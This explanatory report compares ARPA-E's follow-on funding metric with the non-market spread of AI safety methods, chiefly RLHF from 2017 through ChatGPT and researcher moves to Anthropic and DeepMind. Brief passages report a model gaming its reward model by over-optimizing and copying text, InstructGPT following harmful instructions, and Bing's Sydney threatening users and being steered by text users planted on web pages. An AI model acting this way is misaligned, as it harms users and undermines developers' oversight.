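# How AI safety methods spread without being sold: papers, open-source code and researcher moves

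## The question, and how ARPA-E counts success

AI safety research aims to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence systems. Some of it concerns training models, for example to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Other research concerns testing models before release or monitoring them in use. The researchers work at universities, nonprofits and the companies that build the models. For most of the field's history, they have published their methods, often with the code.

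*Non-market diffusion* is the spread of a method between organizations without a sale, a license or an investment in its originators. For example, a company that trains chatbots can read a paper, rewrite the method in its own code and put it into a product that hundreds of millions of people use. The group that invented the method gets citations, and perhaps job offers for its members. University researchers published a training method called direct preference optimization in 2023, and model developers then adopted it in this way. Hiring also counts, because the new employer pays the researcher a salary but the laboratory where the researcher learned the method receives nothing.

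This makes it hard for government agencies and foundations that pay for early research to tell, some years later, whether anyone used the results. One common measure is *follow-on funding*, the private money that a project's team raises after a public or philanthropic grant. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds energy technology for the US government, tracks this figure, and its supporters quote it prominently. ARPA-E is a reasonable comparison for AI safety because it also pays for work that companies would probably underfund.

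### What ARPA-E is and what it tracks

Congress authorized ARPA-E in 2007, and the agency began operating in 2009 as a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy, modeled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. ARPA-E's *The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Overview* (2024) describes the agency's focus as energy technologies too early for private-sector investment. The agency hires technical experts as program directors for a few years at a time and gives them wide freedom to choose a problem and the teams to work on it. According to the Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal year 2027, *Advanced Research Projects Agency*, a program lasts about three years, and its teams have to meet commercial as well as technical milestones. A separate staff of technology-to-market advisers helps the teams look for a route to commercial use.

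OMB's *Advanced Research Projects Agency*, an entry in the White House budget office's inventory of federal programs, lists the "key early indicators" that ARPA-E follows: private follow-on funding, new companies, partnerships with other government agencies, publications, inventions and patents. As of September 2024, 250 project teams had raised more than $13.5 billion from private sources. Teams had formed 166 companies, and 372 teams had partnered with other government agencies. The projects had produced 7,818 journal articles and 1,187 US patents. The agency also counts licenses, which numbered 468 by March 2026, according to AAU's *ARPA-E* (2026), a briefing by the Association of American Universities.

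In an older fact sheet, ARPA-E (2016) explained why it tracked companies, government partners and private investors. A team at a university or national laboratory can speed up commercialization by starting a company. The Defense Department or another agency can carry development further. Private investors supply the money to move a technology forward. Each indicator is a sign that the project can continue after the grant ends.

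In March 2026, AAU reported that ARPA-E had granted $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects, which had attracted nearly $15.2 billion in private follow-on funding, or about $3.60 per public dollar. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reported nearly the same totals in August. *ARPA-E* (2026), published by the advocacy group C3 Solutions on September 30, gives a newer count of $4.3 billion granted to more than 1,750 projects. Of those, 293 attracted nearly $20 billion in private funding, or about $4.60 per public dollar granted to all projects.

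| Date | Public grants | Private follow-on | Private dollars per public dollar | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | $1.5 billion | $1.8 billion | 1.2 | OMB |
| January 2024 | $3.68 billion | $11.8 billion | 3.2 | ARPA-E |
| September 2024 | $4.07 billion | $13.5 billion | 3.3 | OMB |
| March 2026 | $4.21 billion | $15.2 billion | 3.6 | AAU |
| September 2026 | $4.3 billion | nearly $20 billion | 4.6 | C3 Solutions |

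The ratio has nearly quadrupled since 2017. The age of the grants probably explains a good part of this, since a team that won one in 2010 can still be raising money in 2026. An evaluation in 2017, when the agency had been operating for eight years, would have found that private investors had done little more than match the public money.

About one in six projects received all of the private follow-on funding. The rest have not necessarily failed by the agency's own indicators, since in September 2024 more projects had a government partner than had private follow-on funding.

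The total is also the sum of everything the teams raised, without separating ARPA-E's contribution from everyone else's. Fervo Energy, a geothermal company, shows why that separation is difficult. In 2019 ARPA-E awarded it $1.2 million to work on sensing how water moves through fractured rock, using fiber-optic cable and small seismic waves. The sensing mattered, but C3 Solutions notes that Fervo developed much of its core drilling and reservoir technology with private capital. Later investors were paying for both the sensing and the privately funded technology.

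ARPA-E does collect some information about use itself. A grantee who keeps the title to an invention (software counts) must report on its use every year for at least ten years. *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026), an audit by the Energy Department's Office of Inspector General, found that the agency did not check these reports. In a sample of 20 awards with 62 inventions, some or all of the reports were missing for six inventions. The audit did not examine the follow-on total. Even a perfect set of reports would miss much of the use of a freely published method, because the invention's owner files the reports, and strangers who read the paper and apply the idea don't have to file anything.

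### Why the figure suits hardware

A successful energy project typically ends with a prototype, which does nothing for the power supply until someone builds a factory or drills a field of wells. The magazine Grist describes the stretch between experiment and big business as a "valley of death", where a technology may need years or decades of spending before it makes a profit. ARPA-E cannot pay for that, since its entire budget for fiscal 2026 was $350 million. Natron Energy, a grantee that worked on sodium-ion batteries, planned a single factory that would have cost four times as much, $1.4 billion. The company failed to find investors for the plant and shut down in 2025.

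So a new battery or reactor almost always needs outside investment before anyone can use it. Since 2019, ARPA-E has run an extra program, SCALEUP, for past grantees whose concept works but who still have to prove it at a scale that would persuade investors.

The figure is useful to a funder in other ways. An investor who puts in $50 million has presumably checked the technology carefully, and the agency benefits from that judgment. Dollars can also be added up across batteries, magnets and wells, which have no common unit of performance. The total helps in budget fights too. AAU cited it when asking for robust support for the agency, a month before the administration requested a 43 percent cut. But the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) cautioned that no single metric can settle whether a project succeeded.

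A safety method for language models faces a much smaller gap between invention and use. The companies in a position to use it already have the computers and engineers. They need a description of the method and some staff time to try it, and if it works, they can put it into the next model they train without anyone having to invest in the inventors.

### Which research outputs are public goods

Economists sort goods by whether they are *rival*, meaning one party's use leaves less for others, and *excludable*, meaning the holder can keep others from using them. A *public good* is neither rival nor easily excludable. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues in a group centered on Oxford, applies this scheme to AI. Its examples of the four combinations are an oil reserve (rival and excludable, a private good), ocean fish stocks (rival but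 hard to exclude others from, a common good), satellite networks (excludable but not rival, a club good) and a stable climate (a public good).

"Safety research" covers several things that land in different boxes.

A published method is a public good. Ten companies can train models with the same algorithm without using it up. Once the paper is free to read, its authors can't practically stop a competitor from learning the idea, although a patent could restrict commercial use for a time. Blomquist and colleagues class academic journals as club goods, presumably because subscriptions keep people out, but they also note that free preprints have been the norm in AI safety.

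A code library is not rival either, since copying it leaves the original intact. Whether it is excludable depends on its license and where it is hosted. It is a public good if it is on a public site under a license that lets anyone use it, and a club good if it is on a company's private server. Unlike algorithms, libraries also need upkeep, and the maintainers' time is rival because hours spent on one user's bug can't be spent on another's.

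A trained researcher knows things that papers leave out, such as which settings fail, how to brief the people who label the data, and what to do when a training run goes wrong. Someone who has learned this by doing it can usually hold only one full-time job, and the employer can keep competitors from using those hours. Blomquist and colleagues therefore count specialized talent as rival and excludable, along with computing power and research funding. That makes it a private good in the economist's sense, even when a public grant paid for the training. Researchers can teach colleagues what they know without losing it, but the employer has a large say in who those colleagues are.

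A result that a company never publishes is a club good with one member. It is non-rival because it could serve every developer equally well, but the company excludes everyone else by keeping it secret.

People use "AI safety" to mean both the research discussed above and the *safety of AI systems* themselves. Whether the latter is a public good is a separate question. If the world's AI systems cause no catastrophe, everyone benefits, including people who paid nothing toward it and countries that build no AI. Blomquist and colleagues compare this with clean air or a stable climate. They are less definite about safety knowledge, which may be another public good or a tool for providing the main one, as medical knowledge is for public health.

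Safer models and public knowledge of safety methods don't always go together. A developer can make its model safer with a method it keeps secret from competitors, and a university group can publish an excellent method that no developer applies. Contributions to the two also add up differently. A discovery needs to happen only once, since everyone can use it afterwards, and the Oxford paper calls this the "single best-shot" case. The safety of systems in use is closer to disease control, where trouble at the weakest point can spread to everyone. A good method therefore provides most of its benefit only after many developers have adopted it, which is why a funder of safety research should care about measuring adoption.

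A standard reason to expect too little safety work is that developers pay the whole cost of making their systems safer, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Each developer therefore has some incentive to let others do the work. But safety and performance are often hard to separate. Blomquist and colleagues mention reliability improvements, which make a system both safer and a better product. A company may adopt such a method for purely commercial reasons, whatever its inventors intended.

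### What counts as adoption

Developers train a language model in two phases before releasing it to users. In *pretraining*, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The resulting model can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, and then often on preference data, which are records of which of two or more outputs a judge preferred. In this phase, developers also teach the model most of what it should refuse to do. In *deployment*, the developer runs the finished model for customers, usually with other software around it, such as a filter that checks for requests for help with weapons.

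A method is in *production use* when a developer uses it to train or run a model that customers use. This includes techniques used in the model's post-training and filters that screen its live traffic. Trying a published technique on a small research model doesn't count, even if a large AI company does it and publishes the results. Tests before release are a borderline case, because a test doesn't change the model, but the developer may change something because of the result. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what developers disclose, often in a *system card*, a published report on a model's training, tests and safeguards.

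Production use doesn't show that the research made a difference. *Counterfactual adoption* is adoption that would have happened later, or not at all, without the research. If a developer's own staff were a month away from the same idea, the paper saved them a month. That might be useful, but far less so than the method's presence in a popular product would suggest.

Follow-on funding has the same weakness, because some of the billions in the headline total would have come without the grants. Goldstein (2020) found that the startups ARPA-E funded in 2010 went on to produce more patents than similar companies. But when Goldstein and colleagues compared 25 of these startups with 1,262 other clean-energy startups of the same age, the ARPA-E group did no better on a set of business outcomes that included venture capital raised, Physics Today reported. Companies that won an award did later raise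 more than companies that applied and lost, according to *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026), the National Academies' announcement of their latest evaluation.

### The claim and the main objection

The claim under test is that private follow-on funding would be a poor measure of how widely developers adopt AI safety research, because important methods spread through papers, free code and hiring without bringing investment to the groups that invented them. A funder who ranked safety projects by the money they later raised would put some of the most widely used work near the bottom.

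The main opposing view is that free adoption is weak evidence of a method's value. A developer risks little by trying a free method and might soon have developed it independently. Investors risk real money, and on this view a safety group with something companies badly need should be able to raise money from them.

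## Human-feedback training from a 2017 experiment to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers were worried about AI systems whose objectives differ from what people want. Five years later, OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT. Although nobody bought or licensed the method along the way, it is an imperfect example of safety research that follow-on funding would miss. It went from experiment to product inside an organization that had helped to invent it, and Paul Christiano, who led much of the work, doubts that ChatGPT's success depended on it.

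### How the method works

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes to get a higher reward next time. This suits games, which come with a score. But nobody can write down a formula for how well a summary captures an article, and a program that optimizes a crude substitute often scores well without doing what its designers wanted. A training run can also involve millions of outputs, too many for people to score themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a small sample, and a second model, the *reward model*, is trained to predict how they would judge the rest.

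Human-feedback training starts with paid workers, called labelers, who compare two or more outputs for the same input and pick the best one. Researchers prefer this to asking for grades because people are more consistent when they choose the better of two outputs than when they score a single one.

The reward model gives each output a single number, r. To turn these numbers into predictions about people's choices, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in 1952:

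P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here exp is the exponential function. Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(r(A)) gives an equivalent form, in which only the gap between the two scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 percent. The chance is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 88 percent when the gap is 2, and 95 percent when it is 3. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

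An untrained reward model's scores are arbitrary. Training adjusts the model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training program computes a *loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the labeler's choice. If the model gave A a 73 percent chance and the labeler chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the program makes a larger correction to the scores. Since only the gaps between scores matter, the scale has no natural zero, and researchers set one by convention.

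In the last step, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the language model in small steps. Without a further restriction, this tends to go wrong because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgment and learned from a limited sample of text. A language model optimized hard enough against it will produce strange outputs that score well but that no labeler saw.

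Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, as earlier work on dialogue had done:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the reply, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that reply, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β is the strength of the penalty. If training has made a reply ten times as likely, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is 2.3. With β at 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the reply loses 0.23 points of reward. The ratio for a whole reply is the product of the ratios for its words, so if each of 50 words has become twice as likely, the logarithm is about 35 and the reply loses 3.5 points. The average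 of this logarithm over the model's replies is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text that the reward model can score reliably. It also discourages the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. In the 2019 experiments on writing style, labelers judged only the style, so the penalty also served to keep the text coherent and on topic.

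In the ideal result of this training, each reply's probability is its probability under the starting model, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Developers can't list every possible reply, so they use reinforcement learning to approach that ideal. Direct preference optimization (DPO) later used the same formula to skip the reward model.

### Simulated robots and Atari games

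Other groups had tried learning from comparisons since at least 2011, on small problems with hand-designed features. Christiano, who was at OpenAI in 2017, had been writing since 2015 about training AI on people's evaluations of its actions. He has recalled that most machine learning researchers he talked to considered it impractical because human judgments cost too much. He thought of using simulated judgments to show that the number needed could be manageable. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that a demonstration with real people would be more convincing.

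In the experiments, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip that looked better. Each choice took three to five seconds. The program had no access to the game's score or the robot's true reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough for it to perform nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning that used the true reward.

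Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 comparisons per game, the program learned a good deal on most of the seven tested but often fell short of ordinary training. It never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than ordinary training with the same kind of algorithm, because labelers rewarded any progress toward passing another car, while the game's own score gave the program too little feedback. Each result with real people came from a single training run, so small differences don't mean much.

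Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviors for which no score existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took one of the researchers less than an hour. A backflip is easy to recognize but hard to reward with a formula. Human judgment was no longer the obstacle that other researchers had supposed. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1 percent of what the program did. For an Atari game, about 5,000 comparisons would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

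When the team collected all the comparisons before training began, the program sometimes learned only half the task. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept the ball in play indefinitely. This failure, which shaped the later work, showed that labelers had to keep judging new behavior during training so that the reward model could learn about it.

### From copied sentences to good summaries

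In mid-2017, Christiano and Alec Radford, a language-model researcher at OpenAI, built a prototype of RLHF for language models, but it did not look good enough to scale up. Christiano meant to finish a version in the first half of 2018. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in 2017 and shared that goal, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first project in September 2019. Both men regarded RLHF as groundwork for methods in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard to check alone. Such methods need a working way to train on human judgments that are hard to obtain.

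The team used a version of GPT-2, then OpenAI's language model, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Labelers from Scale AI chose the best of four continuations of a passage from a novel. The team used 5,000 of these choices to train a model to write in a cheerful style, and labelers preferred its text to the original model's text 88 percent of the time. They preferred the text of a model trained for vivid description 86 percent of the time.

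Summarization went less well, because the model learned to copy, which the labelers rewarded but the researchers did not want. After training on 60,000 labeler choices, the model wrote summaries that beat human-written ones in 96 percent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84 percent on news articles. But 71 percent of its sentences on Reddit and 98 percent on news were copied whole from the source, and a trivial program that always returned the first three sentences did slightly better than the model. Ziegler and colleagues had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is rarely false. They also suspected that some labelers looked for copied text as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

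The next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), was mostly an effort to get better judgments. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to control than in the continuous system of 2019. They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and measured agreement throughout. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77 percent of pairs, while researchers agreed with one another on 73 percent. The dataset grew to 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries.

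The team used a reward model to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries to those Reddit users had written of their own posts 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. A version with 6.7 billion parameters did better than the small one. People still preferred its summaries about 65 percent of the time after an adjustment for length, which was needed because the trained models wrote longer summaries and the reward model was biased toward length.

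Stiennon and colleagues also trained models to optimize harder for the reward model's score by weakening the penalty for drifting from the original model. As optimization increased, people liked the summaries more at first, then less. At the extreme, people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days), and labeling took thousands of hours. Because of the expense, the team did not compare the method with spending the same money on high-quality examples for a model to imitate. The missing comparison matters for the later argument about ChatGPT, which concerns whether imitation would have done nearly as well.

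### From the safety team to the product

Christiano took over the team when Irving left OpenAI. By his account, the 2020 paper refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members of the team began applying the results to OpenAI's commercial models. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, succeeded him.

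The commercial model was GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and which customers used through an API, an interface for software developers. It had gone through no post-training, so when a customer asked for a story about a frog, it might produce more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to it with about 40 contractors:

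1. The contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was a cheap way to train the reward model.
3. The model then practiced on 31,000 customer prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers.

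OpenAI named the result InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. These judgments came from the people whose preferences had shaped the model, but labelers who had contributed no training data agreed with them.

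The safety results were mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for respectful language. It did no better on tests of bias. When users explicitly asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's because it was better at following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was that they generally followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

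RLHF initially made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating from French. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax" and warned that developers might not adopt a technique if the tax was high. They removed most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning.

The final training runs for the largest model also used little computing, less than 2 percent of what had gone into GPT-3. Apart from that, OpenAI needed only a few dozen contractors.

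The training also depended on requests from real users. Most of the prompts came from people trying out an earlier version of the models on OpenAI's website. Public collections of language tasks worked less well. When the team trained GPT-3 on two of them, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78 and 79 percent of the time. A university group could have copied the algorithm from the 2020 paper, but it would have had more trouble obtaining tens of thousands of user requests or a model like GPT-3.

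On January 27, 2022, InstructGPT became the default on the API. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), called this the first application of the company's alignment research to its product. In a footnote, OpenAI said the deployed models used the same human feedback data as the models in the paper but a "slightly different training method." The company later disclosed that text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, the main instruction-following models on the API for most of 2022, had been trained to imitate human-written answers and model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Human judgments had shaped a commercial product, but without a reward model or reinforcement learning. RLHF in the strict sense reached the main text model only with text-davinci-003, on November 28, 2022.

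ChatGPT followed two days later. OpenAI (2022) said it used the InstructGPT method with slight differences in the data, starting from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies from the model. About half of InstructGPT's 20 authors appear in ChatGPT's acknowledgments, so they brought their know-how to the product. ChatGPT was often wordy, a known flaw of the method that OpenAI blamed partly on trainers who preferred longer answers.

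### One organization, with a changing legal form

Non-market diffusion, by definition, requires a method to spread between organizations. The work from the 2019 language experiments to ChatGPT doesn't count, because the method moved from OpenAI's safety researchers to the company's own product. Only the 2017 paper was a joint project, with authors from OpenAI and DeepMind, which belonged to Google's parent company.

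OpenAI was a nonprofit when that paper came out. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) reported that most of OpenAI's future work would take place in this "capped profit" company, which limited its investors' returns and answered to the nonprofit's board. The papers of 2019, 2020 and 2022 and the release of ChatGPT all date from this period. On October 28, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders.

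This history shows why follow-on funding is hard to use as a measure. If a foundation had paid for the 2017 experiment, it could have pointed to the billions that investors later put into OpenAI. But those investors were paying for GPT-3, the computers and the staff as well as for RLHF, and the total would not show how much each contributed. ARPA-E had the same problem with Fervo's investors, though the sums were smaller.

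### The dispute over ChatGPT's success

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. That month, Christiano published a defense of his work on RLHF. Critics in the AI safety community had argued that the work had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports that community, was the most persistent critic in the debate that followed. Both men took it for granted that RLHF was in use, but they disagreed about what would have happened without it.

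Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He did not think that others were about to develop RLHF systems themselves. GPT-3 had been available for about two and a half years (he said one and a half), and no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in that time. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

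Christiano thought that imitation worked nearly as well as human feedback, and that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example dialogues. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was a free chat assistant anyone could open in a browser, whereas earlier models had been tools for developers. The underlying model was also better than GPT-3. Most people had not noticed two years of progress, and he thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

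Christiano also thought RLHF was inevitable, because other people would have developed it as it became commercially valuable. He expected that John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good, since Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. This example did not persuade Habryka, who replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it removed a commercial bottleneck. Habryka wanted to see companies with no connection to Christiano's circle develop the method independently.

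The closest thing to a direct test of RLHF is a comparison of two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002, which learned by imitation, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. Christiano cited head-to-head comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. The figures in Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* fit that description fairly well. On 250 restaurant and shop reviews, 003 was slightly worse at telling positive from negative when the prompt contained four examples (87.2 percent correct against 91.6 percent), but more than 30 percent more accurate when it contained none. It was also far better at rhyme, and its summaries were about 65 percent longer.

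The improvement was therefore largest when a user just typed a request, which is how most people use a chatbot. This supports Habryka's side more than "modest" suggests. But Scale AI had supplied OpenAI with the human feedback for 003, so it had a reason to like the result. The two models may also have differed in other ways, since OpenAI generally trained each new model on the best data it had at the time. OpenAI had also used labelers' ratings to select part of 002's training text, so the comparison shows only what reinforcement learning added to human ratings, which is less than what the whole research program added.

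InstructGPT's own results include a cleaner version of this test. About 73 percent of the time, labelers preferred the RLHF model to a model of the same size that had only imitated the contractors' answers. That rate corresponds to the reward gap of 1 in the worked example. This clear advantage doesn't settle the matter either, because the RLHF model had gone through the same imitation training and then received a second, larger set of human judgments. Nobody has published how well the imitation model would have done if OpenAI had spent the extra money on more and better example answers.

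In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing. Users discovered that its internal name was Sydney and that it could become hostile and threaten them. Habryka relied on outsiders' guesses that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. If they were right, Sydney was the result of using the next best method, and he judged it commercially unviable. On this view, average scores on tidy benchmarks understate the value of RLHF, because a company that releases a chatbot to the public worries most about its worst answers, particularly when people are trying to provoke them.

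The example depends on those guesses about Microsoft's training. Others in the debate pointed out that text-davinci-002, which also had no reinforcement learning, did not repeat itself the way Sydney did, so Microsoft may simply have done the imitation training badly. Sydney also read web pages while it answered, and some users planted text on those pages to steer it. Habryka granted that poor data was a plausible explanation, but predicted that more imitation training alone would still leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

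Christiano initially called the $10 billion estimate unreasonable. He said he could probably accept it after Habryka explained that he was measuring it against worldwide AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which makes it 2 to 5 percent. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Both guesses cover ChatGPT as a whole. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had produced a speed-up of a few tenths of a percent over that period, or a few days. He called this a wild guess, and nobody has a method for checking it.

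### What this leaves unknown about counterfactual adoption

We know for certain that RLHF was used in production because OpenAI announced it. The evidence is mixed on how much later a developer would have adopted the method if the safety researchers had worked on something else.

Some of the evidence favors Christiano's view that others would have developed the method. The Bradley-Terry formula was 65 years old in 2017, and several groups had already trained programs on human comparisons. In 2019, during the GPT-2 experiments, a separate group led by Florian Böhm trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it to train a summarizer. Other researchers were using human feedback for dialogue and translation, and more people were combining these public techniques each year.

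The evidence for a real delay is that OpenAI needed about five years to combine them well enough to get from the backflip experiment to ChatGPT. In that time its team built a prototype that failed and a model that learned to copy, and had to rebuild its system for managing labelers. The language work took about 2.5 times as long as Christiano had estimated. Someone starting in 2020, once GPT-3 had shown the commercial value of obedient language models, would have had larger models and more money, but would still have had to learn most of this by trial and error.

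Christiano's defense of the work and Habryka's criticism of it both depend on RLHF having arrived earlier than it would have without the safety team. Christiano argues that having it early let researchers move on sooner to harder safety problems. The team deserves little credit for ChatGPT's better behavior, and little blame for the investment race, if the method was coming within months anyway, but a lot of both if it would have taken years. A funder who measured success by adoption would count RLHF as a success in either case, while one who shared Habryka's views would count its adoption as a harm.

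## Researchers who carried the method to Anthropic and DeepMind

By the end of 2022, Anthropic and DeepMind had used RLHF to train their own chat assistants, and former OpenAI staff had worked on both. These assistants are a better test than ChatGPT of whether a method can spread without being sold, because RLHF moved between organizations, although DeepMind had employed some of its inventors all along.

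### Who moved, and when

Three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper later worked at Anthropic. The first was Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research. On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that he was leaving after nearly five years. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" planned a new project that would probably focus more on research than on products. The project became Anthropic. Amodei had also co-written OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers on human feedback for language models. An Anthropic paper from April 2022 lists him as an author alongside Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 and 2019 papers, and Amanda Askell, who had worked on InstructGPT while at OpenAI.

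Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model team, went to DeepMind. He had spent two years at OpenAI, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024), so he moved in about 2019. He led the Scalable Alignment Team there until he left in December 2023. By his own account in *Reflections on AISI*, he started work at the British government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) in April 2024. According to Reed, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving has since left to cofound Resolution, a research organization that works on aligning superintelligent AI, and is its chief scientist.

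Jan Leike worked on RLHF at DeepMind for four years before joining OpenAI in early 2021, according to Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. There he helped lead the InstructGPT project. Wikipedia's *Jan Leike* dates his move to Anthropic to May 2024. John Schulman, the lead inventor of the PPO algorithm that OpenAI used for RLHF, followed him there in August 2024. Reuters reported that Schulman wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on work. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*, reported that Schulman left after about five months to join a start-up founded by Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief.

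The people who left OpenAI around the end of 2020 brought RLHF to Anthropic. Leike and Schulman can't have done so, because they arrived two years after Anthropic had a working RLHF assistant. DeepMind had Leike and two of his co-authors on the 2017 paper on its staff before Irving arrived. Irving could add experience of applying RLHF to language models, including on the project whose summarizer had learned to copy.

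Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He did not take a research job at Anthropic or DeepMind. In September 2026 he returned to OpenAI as a board member, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

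Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described a chat assistant built on a model with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers typed any request they liked and chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. They picked the more helpful and honest reply when the aim was helpfulness, but when the aim was harmlessness, they tried to provoke the assistant into bad behavior (red-teaming) and picked the *more harmful* reply. The team collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

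The rest of the procedure was simpler than InstructGPT's. Anthropic's contractors wrote no example answers for the assistant to imitate, and the team did not mix the original training text into the reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues considered only three steps essential: collecting comparisons, training a reward model on them, and reinforcement learning.

For about five weeks, they also retrained the reward model and the assistant roughly once a week on fresh comparisons, then had crowdworkers talk to the new version. The Pong failure of 2017 had shown why labelers should keep judging new behavior. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistants trained this way. Because the crowdworkers may have improved over the same weeks, the team ran a separate experiment that held the amount of data fixed, and its results supported the finding.

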